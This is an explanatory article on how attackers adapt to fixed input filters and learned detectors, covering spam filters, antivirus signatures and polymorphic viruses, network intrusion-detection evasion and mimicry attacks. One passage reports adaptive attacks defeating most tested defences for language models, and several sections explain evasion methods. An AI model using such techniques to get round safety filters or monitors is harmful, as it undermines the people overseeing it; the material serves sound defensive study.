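# Adaptive attackers against fixed input filters, and when learned detectors become necessary

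## Fixed rules, learned detectors and attackers who adapt

An input filter is a program that inspects a message, file or prompt and either blocks it or passes it on to the system it protects. Mail servers use such filters against spam, antivirus programs use them against malware (harmful software), and companies that offer language models use them against prompts that would put the models to harmful use. The oldest filters apply a test that somebody wrote by hand. The test works well at first because its author designed it around recent attacks. Attackers then find out what it blocks and change their attacks, the defender rewrites the test, and the attackers change again. Since the late 1990s, defenders have added classifiers trained on examples of past attacks. How much this helps depends largely on how much attackers can find out about the classifier and how easily they can respond.

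### Filters and the attacks on them

A fixed rule is a test that a person writes by hand and leaves unchanged until the next update, such as "Block any attachment whose name ends in .exe" or a threshold on a single score. A signature is a pattern that a defender takes from a known attack to recognise further copies, such as a forty-byte string found in one virus but not in ordinary programs. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), credits signatures with catching known attacks promptly and efficiently. However, they have difficulty with attacks nobody has seen before, and a signature database needs frequent updates.

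Many fixed rules are lists. A deny-list blocks whatever matches it, such as mail from 500 addresses with a record of fraud. An allow-list admits only what matches it, such as mail from people in the recipient's address book. The allow-list is much harder to evade, since switching to a new address doesn't help an attacker, but it also blocks every stranger with an honest reason to write.

A learned detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. For example, a spam filter might use 10,000 messages that users have sorted into spam and ordinary mail to calculate how strongly each word indicates one or the other. It can therefore flag a message that is not a copy of an earlier one. But until a learned detector is retrained, its decision rule is as fixed as a keyword list.

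Evasion means changing a harmful input so that the detector passes it but it still does harm, as when a spammer writes "l0ttery" for "lottery". Poisoning means feeding a detector misleading examples so that it learns a worse rule. For example, a spammer fills messages with office vocabulary, users report them as spam, and the retrained filter starts to block invoices. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam classifiers. Signatures can therefore be poisoned too if a program derives them from incoming traffic.

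### Why attackers can get past a known rule

A filter cannot measure harm directly. Whether an email will cheat its reader out of money depends on the sender's intentions and on what the reader does next, and neither is in the text. The filter's rule therefore tests a proxy that tends to accompany harm, such as a word, a byte pattern or a score. For example, a mail filter might block any message containing "lottery", "prize" or "inheritance".

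| Message | Harmful? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You have won the lottery. Send your bank details." | Yes | Blocked |
| "You have won the l0ttery. Send your bank details." | Yes | Passed |
| "Your parcel is at customs. Pay the fee here." (there is no parcel) | Yes | Passed |
| "First prize in the school raffle is a bicycle." | No | Blocked |
| "Lunch on Friday?" | No | Passed |

The defender can add "l0ttery" to the list. But if each of the seven letters has two look-alikes, the word has 3⁷ = 2,187 spellings, and the list would need them all. It is better to convert look-alikes back to plain letters before the comparison, which handles every such spelling. That doesn't stop the parcel fraud, which needed no altered spellings. Adding "parcel" and "fee" would catch it, but would also catch delivery notices from real couriers.

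A filter has to block every harmful message an attacker might send, because the attacker needs only one that passes. The cost of finding one limits the attacker. Suppose finding a wording that passes costs *c*, each delivered message earns *g* on average, and *n* messages arrive before the defender changes the rule. The search is profitable whenever *n* × *g* is greater than *c*. For example, a spammer who spends 100 dollars on the search and gets a million messages through breaks even if each message earns a hundredth of a cent on average.

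This suggests judging a filter by how long it withstands attack, as safes are judged. The notes for CS 161, a university course in computer security, describe the TL-30 rating, for a safe that withstands a burglar with safecracking tools for 30 minutes. The owner knows that guards must arrive within that time. Similarly, a filter that takes attackers a week to get past is useful to a defender who updates it daily, but close to useless to one who updates it yearly.

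A learned detector also tests a proxy, but a broader one. It may weigh thousands of words where the list has three, so an attacker may have to alter more of the message, which tends to raise *c*. There is still a gap between the proxy and what the filter is meant to catch. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first demonstrations of this to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could trick a linear spam classifier and leave the message readable. Researchers have since modelled the contest as a game between spammer and filter. Biggio and Roli even say that machine learning can itself be the weakest link in a security system.

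### The cycle in four steps

The contest between filter and attacker runs in a loop, which Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), draw with four phases:

1. Attack. Harmful inputs pass, and the defender has not noticed.
2. Detection. The defender has noticed and is preparing an answer, while harmful inputs still pass.
3. Response. The new rule is in place and blocks the attack, and the attacker has not yet understood why the returns have dried up.
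4. Altered attack. The attacker looks for a version that passes. Once they have it, the loop starts again.

The attacker controls the attack and detection steps, in that little besides their own resources limits what they can send. The defender controls the response and the altered attack, during which the attacker earns nothing. Each side tries to shorten the steps the other controls, so neither alone decides how long a step lasts. The defender can shorten the attack step with better monitoring, and the detection step by preparing new rules faster. Blocks that are hard to notice lengthen the response, and rules that test something hard to change lengthen the search for an altered attack. The choice between a handwritten rule and a learned one most directly affects the detection step, because a handwritten rule has to wait until somebody works out what the new attacks have in common, while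 a learned rule has to wait for enough labelled examples of them.

Image spam went through about two rounds of attack and defence. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Volumes grew large in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, which made them look much like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out spam programs. Defenders responded with learned detectors that used low-level visual features. Image spam later declined, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

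A defender can also look for weaknesses before attackers do. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) describe a proactive arms race, in which the designer models an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, simulates the resulting attacks, and fixes the weaknesses they expose before putting the classifier into use. They claim only that this delays each step of the real arms race. Attackers have to spend more effort to find a weakness, so the system stays secure for longer with less human attention.

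### What the attacker knows

A static attack set is a fixed collection of known attacks, assembled without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. The three-word filter would catch every message in a static set of old lottery frauds but fail against the first spammer who replaced an "o" with a zero. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim, and it can differ greatly between static and adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adaptively attacked twelve recent defences for language models and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority.

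Attackers also differ in their access to the detector. With white-box access, they know its internals, including the weights of a trained model, and can calculate which change to an input will lower the detector's score fastest. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the result. Some attackers have partial access, such as knowing which features a detector uses but not how it weighs them.

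Black-box access, where attackers can submit inputs and see the results but can't inspect the filter, can be enough to evade it. Suppose a mail filter blocks a 100-word message because of one word on a secret list. A spammer with an account at the same provider can send themselves half the message, see whether it arrives, and keep halving until they find the word, which takes at most seven tests. Learned detectors take more work, but NIST reports that recent black-box techniques can evade machine-learning classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, use their full access to it to work out an evasion, and then try that evasion on the real target, where it often works too. Biggio and Roli add that attackers always know something about their target. Someone trying to evade a malware detector knows what it is for, and has to know roughly what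 kind of evidence it examines, or their changes will have no effect.

Cryptographers have long accepted Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas draws the more general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

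A filter's rule is a poor secret by that standard. A leaked cipher key can be replaced with another random key that is just as good, but a new keyword list must still catch spam, so the defender has few lists to choose from. Every verdict the filter returns also reveals a little about the current list. Secrecy does stop attackers who never test anything, and it slows the others by making them run tests, which lengthens the response step of the cycle. *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Dark Reading, calls the strategy meaningless for defending AI-based systems. That seems too strong for a defender who can use the extra days to prepare the next update. It is still a sound assumption for anyone testing a filter, because a result that depends on the attacker not knowing the rule stops holding once the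 attacker learns it.

### Two error rates and the base rate

A filter can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it lets through. Because attacks are usually rare, a filter can be unusable even when both rates are small.

Say that a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and that its filter catches 99% of attacks. It catches 99 and misses one. The other 999,900 inputs are harmless, and the number of false alarms depends on how many of those the filter blocks:

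| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

Most people guess far too high for the last column, because they overlook the base rate, the frequency of attacks among all inputs. Written out, the share is

real alarms ÷ all alarms = (*A* × *d*) ÷ (*A* × *d* + *H* × *f*),

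where *A* is the number of attacks, *d* the share of them that the filter catches, *H* the number of harmless inputs and *f* the false positive rate. With *H* ten thousand times as large as *A*, the term with *f* swamps the rest. A perfect catch rate would add a single attack to the day's 99, while a tenfold cut in false positives spares 9,000 harmless inputs.

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of the traces, 58% of its alarms would still be real. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what such systems can do. Studies of operators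 in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If a filter blocks inputs and nobody reviews its decisions, false positives affect users instead. At a million messages or requests a day, a 1% false positive rate would block about 10,000 harmless ones. A defender therefore cannot answer every evasion by making the filter stricter.

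The false positive rate also tends to change more slowly than the catch rate, because people who write harmless mail mostly ignore the filter. The 99% catch rate holds only for the mix of attacks it was measured on. If every attacker switches the next day to the one attack that got through, the catch rate drops to zero, even though the filter hasn't changed.

### Two kinds of drift

Concept drift is change over time in the inputs a detector receives, whatever the cause. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, point to ordinary causes in security data, such as the rapid appearance of new protocols and software. Even without an attacker, a malware detector trained in one year will receive harmless programs the next year that are unlike any in its training data.

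Adversarial drift is the part of the change in a detector's inputs that the detector itself causes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it by three features: only the malicious inputs change, the direction of the change depends on the classifier in use, and the change is always meant to make that classifier fail. Two defenders who train different classifiers on the same data will therefore face different drifts, so the designer has some influence over how attackers adapt.

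Retraining on fresh examples repairs ordinary drift until the inputs change again. Under adversarial drift, attackers respond to the retrained detector by searching for an altered attack that evades it. Adversarial drift is also harder to notice. A defender can check the detector's verdicts against labels, but labeling by hand is slow and expensive. A program that monitors the inputs for statistical change needs no labels, but it raises alarms over harmless changes and can miss harmful ones. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used methods miss certain patterns of drift entirely.

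In the worst case, which Sethi and Kantardzic adopt from earlier work, attackers learn enough about the harmless training data to imitate it perfectly on every feature the detector measures. Retraining on those features is then useless because they no longer separate attacks from harmless inputs, so the defender has to find new features to measure. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that making a detector slightly easier to evade can be worthwhile if it lets the defender notice evasions and recover.

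## Virus and network signatures, 1984 to 2004

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, so running an infected program spreads it further. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes an early experiment, from November 1983, with a virus that took eight hours to write. In five trials on a shared Unix computer, it gave the attacker full control in under half an hour on average. Viruses were still rare on personal computers around 1990, but *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) reports that people had written more than 10,000 for the DOS operating system by November 1996. Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, thought antivirus companies were partly responsible for how sophisticated viruses had become, because each improvement in their products led virus writers to look for new ways to hide them. This is an early description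 of what later authors called adversarial drift.

### How a scanner matches signatures

The first file viruses attached identical copies of themselves to every program they infected. When antivirus researchers received a new virus, they looked for a sequence of machine instructions that occurred in every infected file and in no other program. They added this sequence, called a signature, to a list, and antivirus scanners searched every program file on a computer for the listed signatures.

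Comparing bytes takes little computation, and a match is easy to explain because it identifies the virus and its location in the file. Matches are also rarely wrong. If the bytes in a file were random, a ten-byte signature would match at any given position with a probability of 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. Real machine code is much more repetitive, but a long sequence from the middle of a virus is still unlikely to appear elsewhere. Scanners need this accuracy because infected files are rare.

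Speed was the first problem, because searching hundreds of kilobytes for hundreds of signatures took a long time on a 4.77-megahertz processor. Researchers noticed that almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could search less than 8 kilobytes per file and still find the vast majority. Later scanners started at the program's first instruction, followed any jumps, and searched only where these led. Both shortcuts added an assumption about where viruses sit, and virus writers could evade the scanners by violating it.

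### Encrypted, polymorphic and metamorphic viruses

Virus writers responded to signatures with encrypted viruses. Each has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine, or decryptor, which runs first and unscrambles the body in memory. Most encrypted viruses use a new key for each infection. As a toy example, suppose the body is the word COPY and the key is the number of places to shift each letter. One infected file contains DPQZ and the next contains EQRA, so a scanner looking for COPY finds neither. Signatures had relied on a virus's instructions looking the same in every infected file, which was no longer true.

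Virus writers could not encrypt the decryptor, though, because the processor has to run it directly. Every copy of the virus carried the same decryptor, so researchers took their signatures from it. Decryptors are short, often with little more than 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, so the new signatures were more likely to match harmless programs. To guard against this, scanners that found a match then tried to decrypt the suspected virus body, assuming it used one of a few simple schemes. This often worked because many encrypted viruses used weak encryption.

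A polymorphic virus changes its decryptor as well. Its mutation engine writes a new decryptor for each infection, using different instructions to do the same job. Infected files therefore no longer had a fixed byte sequence in common, even in the decryptor. The more complex engines can generate billions of billions of billions of decryptors. (Purely random changes would usually crash the infected program and alert the user.) At first researchers wrote a separate detection program for each difficult engine, which tried to recognise the kind of code that engine produced. Writing one could take days or months. These programs also slowed the scanner and were prone to false positives, because a legitimate program can look much like a decryptor.

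In the mid-1990s several companies began using emulators, a method Nachenberg calls generic decryption. The scanner loads a suspect file into a simulated computer, where it can't do any damage, and runs it. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the decryptor unscrambles the body, however complicated the encryption, and the scanner finds an ordinary signature of the body in the simulated memory. Researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, while virus writers often spent weeks or months on a mutation engine.

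Emulation also had limits. Since most files are clean, the scanner usually has to stop without having found anything. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes per file would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but few users would wait that long. If the scanner stops after 15 instructions, a virus can evade it by starting with instructions that do nothing. A simulated computer can also differ from a real one. A decryptor that uses instructions specific to the 80286 processor might fail in an emulator of the later 80486 but still work on users' older machines. Emulating every file on each of about 20 processor types would have made the scanner unusably slow.

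A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body with each infection. It reorders its parts, inserts instructions that have no effect, and replaces instructions with equivalent ones, so that "add 5" might become "add 7, subtract 2". Scanners with emulators relied on a constant body eventually appearing in memory, but a metamorphic virus has none. Some viruses also check whether they are running in an emulator and behave differently if they are. In *Hunting for Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie (2001) noted that metamorphic viruses had already existed under DOS, and expected their Windows successors to be the next challenge for most scanners. Some products had already failed to survive polymorphic viruses, and others had failed to survive viruses that spread through macros in documents.

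Besides being limited, emulation took a lot of computation. Perriot's *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* explores an alternative borrowed from compilers, which simplify code to make it run faster. Simplification can turn "add 7, subtract 2" back into "add 5" before the scanner looks for a signature, just as a filter can turn "l0ttery" back into "lottery" before comparing it with a keyword list. This handles many variants at once, but Cohen's work in the 1980s implies that it cannot handle all of them.

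### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a program could determine, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Suppose that somebody has written such a detector, *D*. It accepts any program as input, always finishes, and returns "virus" if the program infects others and "harmless" if it doesn't. An attacker with a copy of *D* can then write a program *P* that works as follows:

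1. Run *D* on *P* itself.
2. If the result is "harmless", infect another program.
3. If the result is "virus", stop without infecting anything.

If *D* returns "virus", *P* never infects anything, and if *D* returns "harmless", *P* infects another program, so *D* is wrong either way. But *D* was supposed to be right about every program, so no such detector can exist. Computer scientists call a question like this undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running.

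In the 1987 paper, Cohen extends the argument to pairs of programs. Suppose a checker can always tell whether two variants of a virus do the same thing. An attacker can write two variants that both run the checker on the pair, then act differently if the result is "same" and alike if the result is "different". The checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. This also limits code simplification, because if a simplifier could reduce all equivalent programs to one standard form, simplifying both variants and comparing the results would do the checker's job.

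Watching what a program does doesn't avoid the problem either. Cohen notes that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, although it is legitimate. Whether a compiler does this depends on the code it is given, so a defender who wants to predict its behaviour has to inspect that code and faces the original question again.

The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors. It shows that every detector makes at least one mistake, on a program designed around that detector, but it doesn't establish how often a detector errs on the viruses that people actually write. A different detector might catch *P* easily. Cohen says that some scheme will detect any given virus, but that every scheme will also miss some virus. His example virus puts the number 1234567 on the first line of each file it infects, to avoid infecting the same file twice. A defender can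 stop it by refusing to run files that start with that number, but the attacker can then change the number to 123456.

The proof also assumes that the detector must neither miss a virus nor flag a harmless program. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy. A filter that blocks every program never misses a virus, and an allow-list blocks every program not on it without analyzing what the program does. Cohen also considers accepting some errors of both kinds to catch a large number of viruses. For example, a defender could set a threshold on activity that is rare in normal use. An attacker who knew the threshold could keep the virus below it, but the virus would then have to spread more slowly.

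Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a perfect detector is impossible, but that designers can choose an easier problem and look for methods that do well on it in practice. Cohen's result also gives no reason to prefer learned detectors to signatures, or the reverse, because the attacker would write *P* in the same way whether *D* was a list of signatures or a classifier trained on a million files.

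### Network monitors that read something else

A signature can also fail when the attack contains exactly the bytes it describes. By the late 1990s, many organisations used network intrusion detection systems, which search a copy of the network's traffic for signatures. Such a system might look for "phf", the name of a web-server script with a known security hole. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that an attacker could send the server a request containing "phf" while the detection system reconstructed a different text.

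Networks carry data in small units called packets, and the receiving computer puts them together again. It also discards some of them, for example because they are damaged. The monitor sees the packets but not what the receiver does with them, so it has to rely on its designers' predictions. If the monitor keeps a packet that the target discards, an attacker can insert extra text that only the monitor reads. If the monitor discards a packet that the target keeps, the attacker can hide part of the request. Ptacek and Newsham call the first method insertion and the second evasion, which is a narrower use of "evasion" than the usual one. In this simplified example each packet carries one letter:

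| Method | Packets sent | Monitor reads | Target reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | p, h, f | phf | phf |
| Insertion: the target discards X | p, X, h, f | pXhf | phf |
| Evasion: the monitor discards h | p, h, f | pf | phf |

Some of these differences are simple bugs. If a monitor doesn't verify checksums, the numbers used to detect damaged packets, its designers can add the check. Other differences arise because the monitor lacks information. A packet carries a counter that limits how many routers can forward it, so it may pass the monitor and expire before it reaches the target. To predict this, the monitor would need an accurate map of the network. Operating systems also differ in how they handle overlapping pieces of a packet. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux sometimes kept the newer data, so the same pieces could produce different text on two machines.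 Ptacek and Newsham list nine such ambiguities and say the list is incomplete.

They tested four popular systems with 27 variations of the "phf" request, including two plain ones to check that each system was working. A computer running FreeBSD, a version of Unix, served as the target and showed what a real machine would receive. All four systems detected the plain requests. Three groups of the other tests show how they went wrong:

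| System | Request split into fragments | Request in packets the target discards | Request in the connection's opening packet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct result | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| RealSecure | Missed in 7 of 7 tests | False alarm in 3 of 3 | Detected |
| NetRanger | Missed in 6 of 6 | False alarm in 1 of 2 | Missed |
| SessionWall-3 | Missed in 7 of 7 | No false alarms in 3 | Missed |
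| Network Flight Recorder | Missed in 7 of 7 | False alarm in 3 of 3 | Detected |

Fragmentation, the splitting of a packet into smaller ones, is an ordinary part of how the internet works, but an attacker could get past all four systems by fragmenting every packet. The other two columns show that stricter monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four, ignored all the packets that the target discarded, but it also ignored data in the opening packet, which the target accepted. RealSecure and Network Flight Recorder had the opposite problem of accepting some packets that the target discarded.

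Ptacek and Newsham warned against treating such counts as scores, because one bug can determine the results of many tests. They also had only limited access to NetRanger, and Network Flight Recorder was a beta version of a general monitoring tool. Still, they concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every system they examined.

Attackers could also exploit systems that responded to an attack by blocking the address it seemed to come from. If an attacker forged an attack from the address of a name server, which computers need to find each other, the monitor would cut the network off from that server. The monitor also received only copies of the traffic, so if an attacker crashed or overloaded it, the traffic kept flowing and the attack could continue undetected.

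Neither a better signature for "phf" nor a learned detector in the same position would have helped with any of this, because either would have received the same wrong text. The antivirus emulator that simulated the wrong processor had a similar weakness. In both cases, the defender had to make the filter interpret the input as the target did before a better decision rule could help much.

### Mimicry attacks on models of normal behaviour

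Some defenders tried anomaly detectors, which don't need descriptions of attacks. An anomaly detector learns what a program normally does and raises an alarm when it does something else, so it can in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before. Unlike a spam filter trained on both spam and legitimate mail, it learns only from harmless examples. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested whether an attacker who knows how such detectors work can evade them. They excluded signature systems because a slight variation of an attack is typically enough to evade those.

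Their example was pH, which monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on. During training, pH records which short sequences of calls occur, using a window of six calls. Afterwards, it slows the program down when it sees a sequence it has not recorded. The delay doubles for each mismatch among the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches delay a call by 1,024 time units.

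An attacker can evade a detector that checks sequences of system calls by padding the attack with calls that don't affect it. For example, a simpler detector might record only pairs of consecutive calls, from a program that normally runs open, read, close, open, write, close. The pair "read, write" never occurs in that run, so an attack that reads and then immediately writes triggers an alarm. But the attacker can use read, close, open, write instead. The detector has recorded every pair in that sequence, and the added close and open can act on an irrelevant file. Wagner and Soto call this a mimicry attack, and found that nearly every system call can serve as padding.

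They assumed that the attacker knows the detector's algorithm and most of its record of normal behaviour. The second assumption is plausible because the same software tends to behave similarly on different machines, so an attacker can build an approximate record by observing their own copy.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server program, using hundreds of large downloads over two days, and chose a published attack on that program more or less at random. pH detected the original attack. They then wrote a search program that represented two sets as networks of states: all sequences of calls that would cause no mismatch, and all padded versions of the attack. Any sequence in both sets would be an attack that pH would miss. The first searches found none, because the attack needed three calls that the attacker could never reach through normal-looking sequences. Wagner and Soto therefore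 changed the attack's method. Instead of opening an interactive session for the attacker, the new version added a secret administrator account to the password file, which needed only eight calls. The search then found a sequence of more than 130 calls that contained those eight and caused no mismatches. Once the software was written, the whole process took a few hours.

Finding a mimicry attack takes more work than changing a few bytes to avoid a signature, but once the attack is in a script, others can use it without repeating that work. The published attack that Wagner and Soto started from already included steps for breaking out of a restricted directory, a common protection, and they had seen the same steps in many other attack scripts. They feared that attackers would similarly build mimicry into their scripts if detectors like pH became popular.

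The experiment shows that the risk exists but not how large it is. Wagner and Soto did not run the finished attack against a machine protected by pH. Instead, they checked the sequence with a related program that applies a stricter test. They studied only one attack, one server program and one detector, and they did not measure how well an attacker could predict the record of normal behaviour on somebody else's machine.

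pH was vulnerable partly because it recorded the names of system calls but not their arguments, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto recommend that designers also monitor arguments and error codes, and that they keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, since an attacker can use any sequence in it. But a smaller record also omits more of the unusual things that legitimate programs do, each of which can then cause a false alarm.

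## Spam filters, 1996 to 2004: from hand-written rules to learned word statistics

Antivirus researchers had to obtain a virus and take it apart before they could write a signature, but anyone with an email address had plenty of spam to study. Spam made up about 10% of email in 1998 and, within ten years, as much as 80%. Until 2002 nearly all spam filters used hand-written rules. Programmers then began to replace these rules with statistics about the words in a user's own mail, which made spam filters among the first learned detectors that millions of people relied on.

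### Headers, keywords and hashes

Some of the earliest filters looked only at where a message came from. Around 1996 two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a deny-list of internet addresses that had sent spam, which network managers used to refuse mail from those addresses. The programmer Paul Graham (2003) estimated that such lists never covered more than about half of the servers that sent spam. Other filters tested the headers, the lines at the top of a message that give its sender, addressee, subject and route, while keyword rules tested the body.

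Hash filters recognised further copies of known spam, much as antivirus signatures recognised copies of a virus. The company Brightmail maintained a network of fake email addresses, so any message sent to one had to be spam. Brightmail then blocked the same message elsewhere. To compare messages quickly, a program reduces each one to a short number called a hash. In a toy version, A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on, and the hash is the sum. "BUY NOW" then has the hash 100, but adding the letters QZ changes it to 143, which no longer matches. Graham reports that hash filters rarely blocked wanted mail but caught only 50 to 70% of spam, because spammers added random text to every copy. Whenever developers found a way to ignore one kind of addition, spammers switched to another.

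SpamAssassin, which Justin Mason released in April 2001, combines many weak rules. Each rule has a score, and the program adds up the scores of all the rules that a message matches. If the total reaches a threshold, SpamAssassin treats the message as spam. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a message matches three rules:

| Rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The subject is entirely in capitals | 1.8 |
| The body contains "click here" | 1.3 |
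| The date is in the future | 2.4 |
| Total | 5.5 |

SpamAssassin would block this message. A friend's email containing "click here" would score only 1.3 and get through, although a plain keyword rule would have blocked it. Some rules have negative scores, so evidence that a message is legitimate lowers its total score.

Graham wrote that the best rule-based filters caught 90 to 95% of spam, with false positive rates as high as 0.5%. But SpamAssassin is free software, so a spammer can run a copy, which amounts to white-box access. In the example, correcting the date lowers the total to 3.1 and the message passes. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) mentions a company that would run a customer's mailing through SpamAssassin and report whether the filter would stop it.

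### How spammers responded to each rule

Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes how spam changed as filters improved. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and was often addressed to "Undisclosed_recipients". These messages became easy to discard when email programs began to filter on headers. Writing a new subject line took a spammer perhaps a minute per mailing, but the rule writer then had to notice the new wording, add a rule for it and check that the rule didn't block wanted mail.

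Filters then began to search the body for words such as "viagra" and "click here". This constrained spammers more, because an advertisement has to mention what it is selling. Spammers kept the words but disguised them, some by inserting punctuation, as in "v.ia.g.ra". Others split words with comments in HTML, the markup language of web pages and formatted email. Email programs don't display these comments, so the recipient saw "click here" while the filter searched text in which the comments interrupted the phrase. Ptacek and Newsham's insertion attack on network monitors relied on the same kind of mismatch.

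A program can insert the comments automatically, so this disguise took the spammer almost no effort. Visible punctuation was slightly worse for the spammer because it made the advertisement harder to read. The rule writer had to write code that removed both, and the mail server had to run that code on every message.

But the disguises also helped filters identify spam, because people who write ordinary mail have no reason to put a comment inside the word "click". Some filters removed the disguise and then counted it against the message. This worked better against tricks that had fewer versions. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Microsoft's Hotmail service had letters written as numerical codes. This was easy to detect, and by 2004 the share had fallen to zero. Spammers could break up words with comments and other markup in many more ways, and the share of spam that did this rose from 7% to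 15% over the same period.

Spammers could tolerate many failures because sending was cheap. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) puts the lowest price at about 200 dollars per million messages and the response rate at 15 per million at most, or about 13 dollars per response. A filter that stops 95% of spam raises the cost per response to about 270 dollars, which few spammers could afford.

### Graham's statistical filter

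Graham spent about six months writing rules before he tried statistics. A search for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, though, and stricter rules blocked more wanted mail. He also had to read thousands of spam messages to find features to test, which he found demoralising. He objected to scores like SpamAssassin's because nobody, including the developer, knows what a score of 3 means, whereas a probability has a definite meaning and can be combined with others by a mathematical rule.

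His filter works as follows:

1. Collect spam and wanted mail, about 4,000 messages of each in Graham's case, and split them into words. Headers and most markup are included.
2. Count how often each word occurs in each collection. Graham doubled the counts for wanted mail, to reduce false positives, and ignored rare words.
3. Divide each count by the number of messages in its collection. The rate in spam divided by the rate in wanted mail gives the odds that a message with this word is spam. Graham limited these to between 1 to 99 and 99 to 1, so that no single word could count for too much.
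4. Take the logarithm of the odds. With base-10 logarithms, a word ten times as common in spam gets +1, and a word ten times as common in wanted mail gets −1.
5. When a message arrives, add up the log-odds of the fifteen words furthest from zero.
6. Block the message if the total is above 0.95, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

Graham multiplied probabilities instead of adding logarithms, but the two calculations are equivalent. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the spam probabilities of the individual words and *P* is that of the message, his formula amounts to

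log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = log(*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)) + log(*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)) + …

Here is the calculation for the message "Cheap mortgage, click tonight", with invented counts from 4,000 messages of each kind:

| Word | Count in spam | Count in wanted mail | Wanted count doubled | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cheap | 400 | 20 | 40 | 10 | +1.0 |
| mortgage | 300 | 3 | 6 | 50 | +1.7 |
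| click | 1,600 | 40 | 80 | 20 | +1.3 |
| tonight | 20 | 100 | 200 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | 1,000 | +3.0 |

The total is well above 0.95, so the filter blocks the message. The odds of 1,000 to 1 are too high because the calculation treats words as independent, when spam that contains "cheap" is also more likely to contain "click". The calculation also starts every message at even odds, regardless of how much of the user's mail is spam. Graham did this because the share in his own mail changed from hour to hour. Fawcett cites another user whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Starting from the true share would have moved that user's totals by up to 1.3 points between days.

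Like SpamAssassin, this filter added up weights and compared the total with a threshold, but Graham didn't have to think of the features. His filter had weights for about 23,000 words, and one of the best indicators of spam turned out to be "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red. Other words indicated wanted mail. Graham often wrote about the programming language Lisp and no spammer did, so "Lisp" worked almost like a password for reaching him.

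Retraining Graham's filter needed no analysis either. In April 2003 spammers suddenly began advertising playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted", and soon stopped. A rule writer would have had to add a rule for the cards and later decide whether to remove it. Users of Graham's filter only had to delete a few of the messages as spam.

He reported in 2002 that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages, with no false positives in about 4,000 wanted messages. An improved version missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages the following winter. By then he had counted 5 false positives in about 7,740 wanted messages, or 0.06%, though he thought the sample too small to trust. These figures come from the mail of one programmer with an unusual vocabulary.

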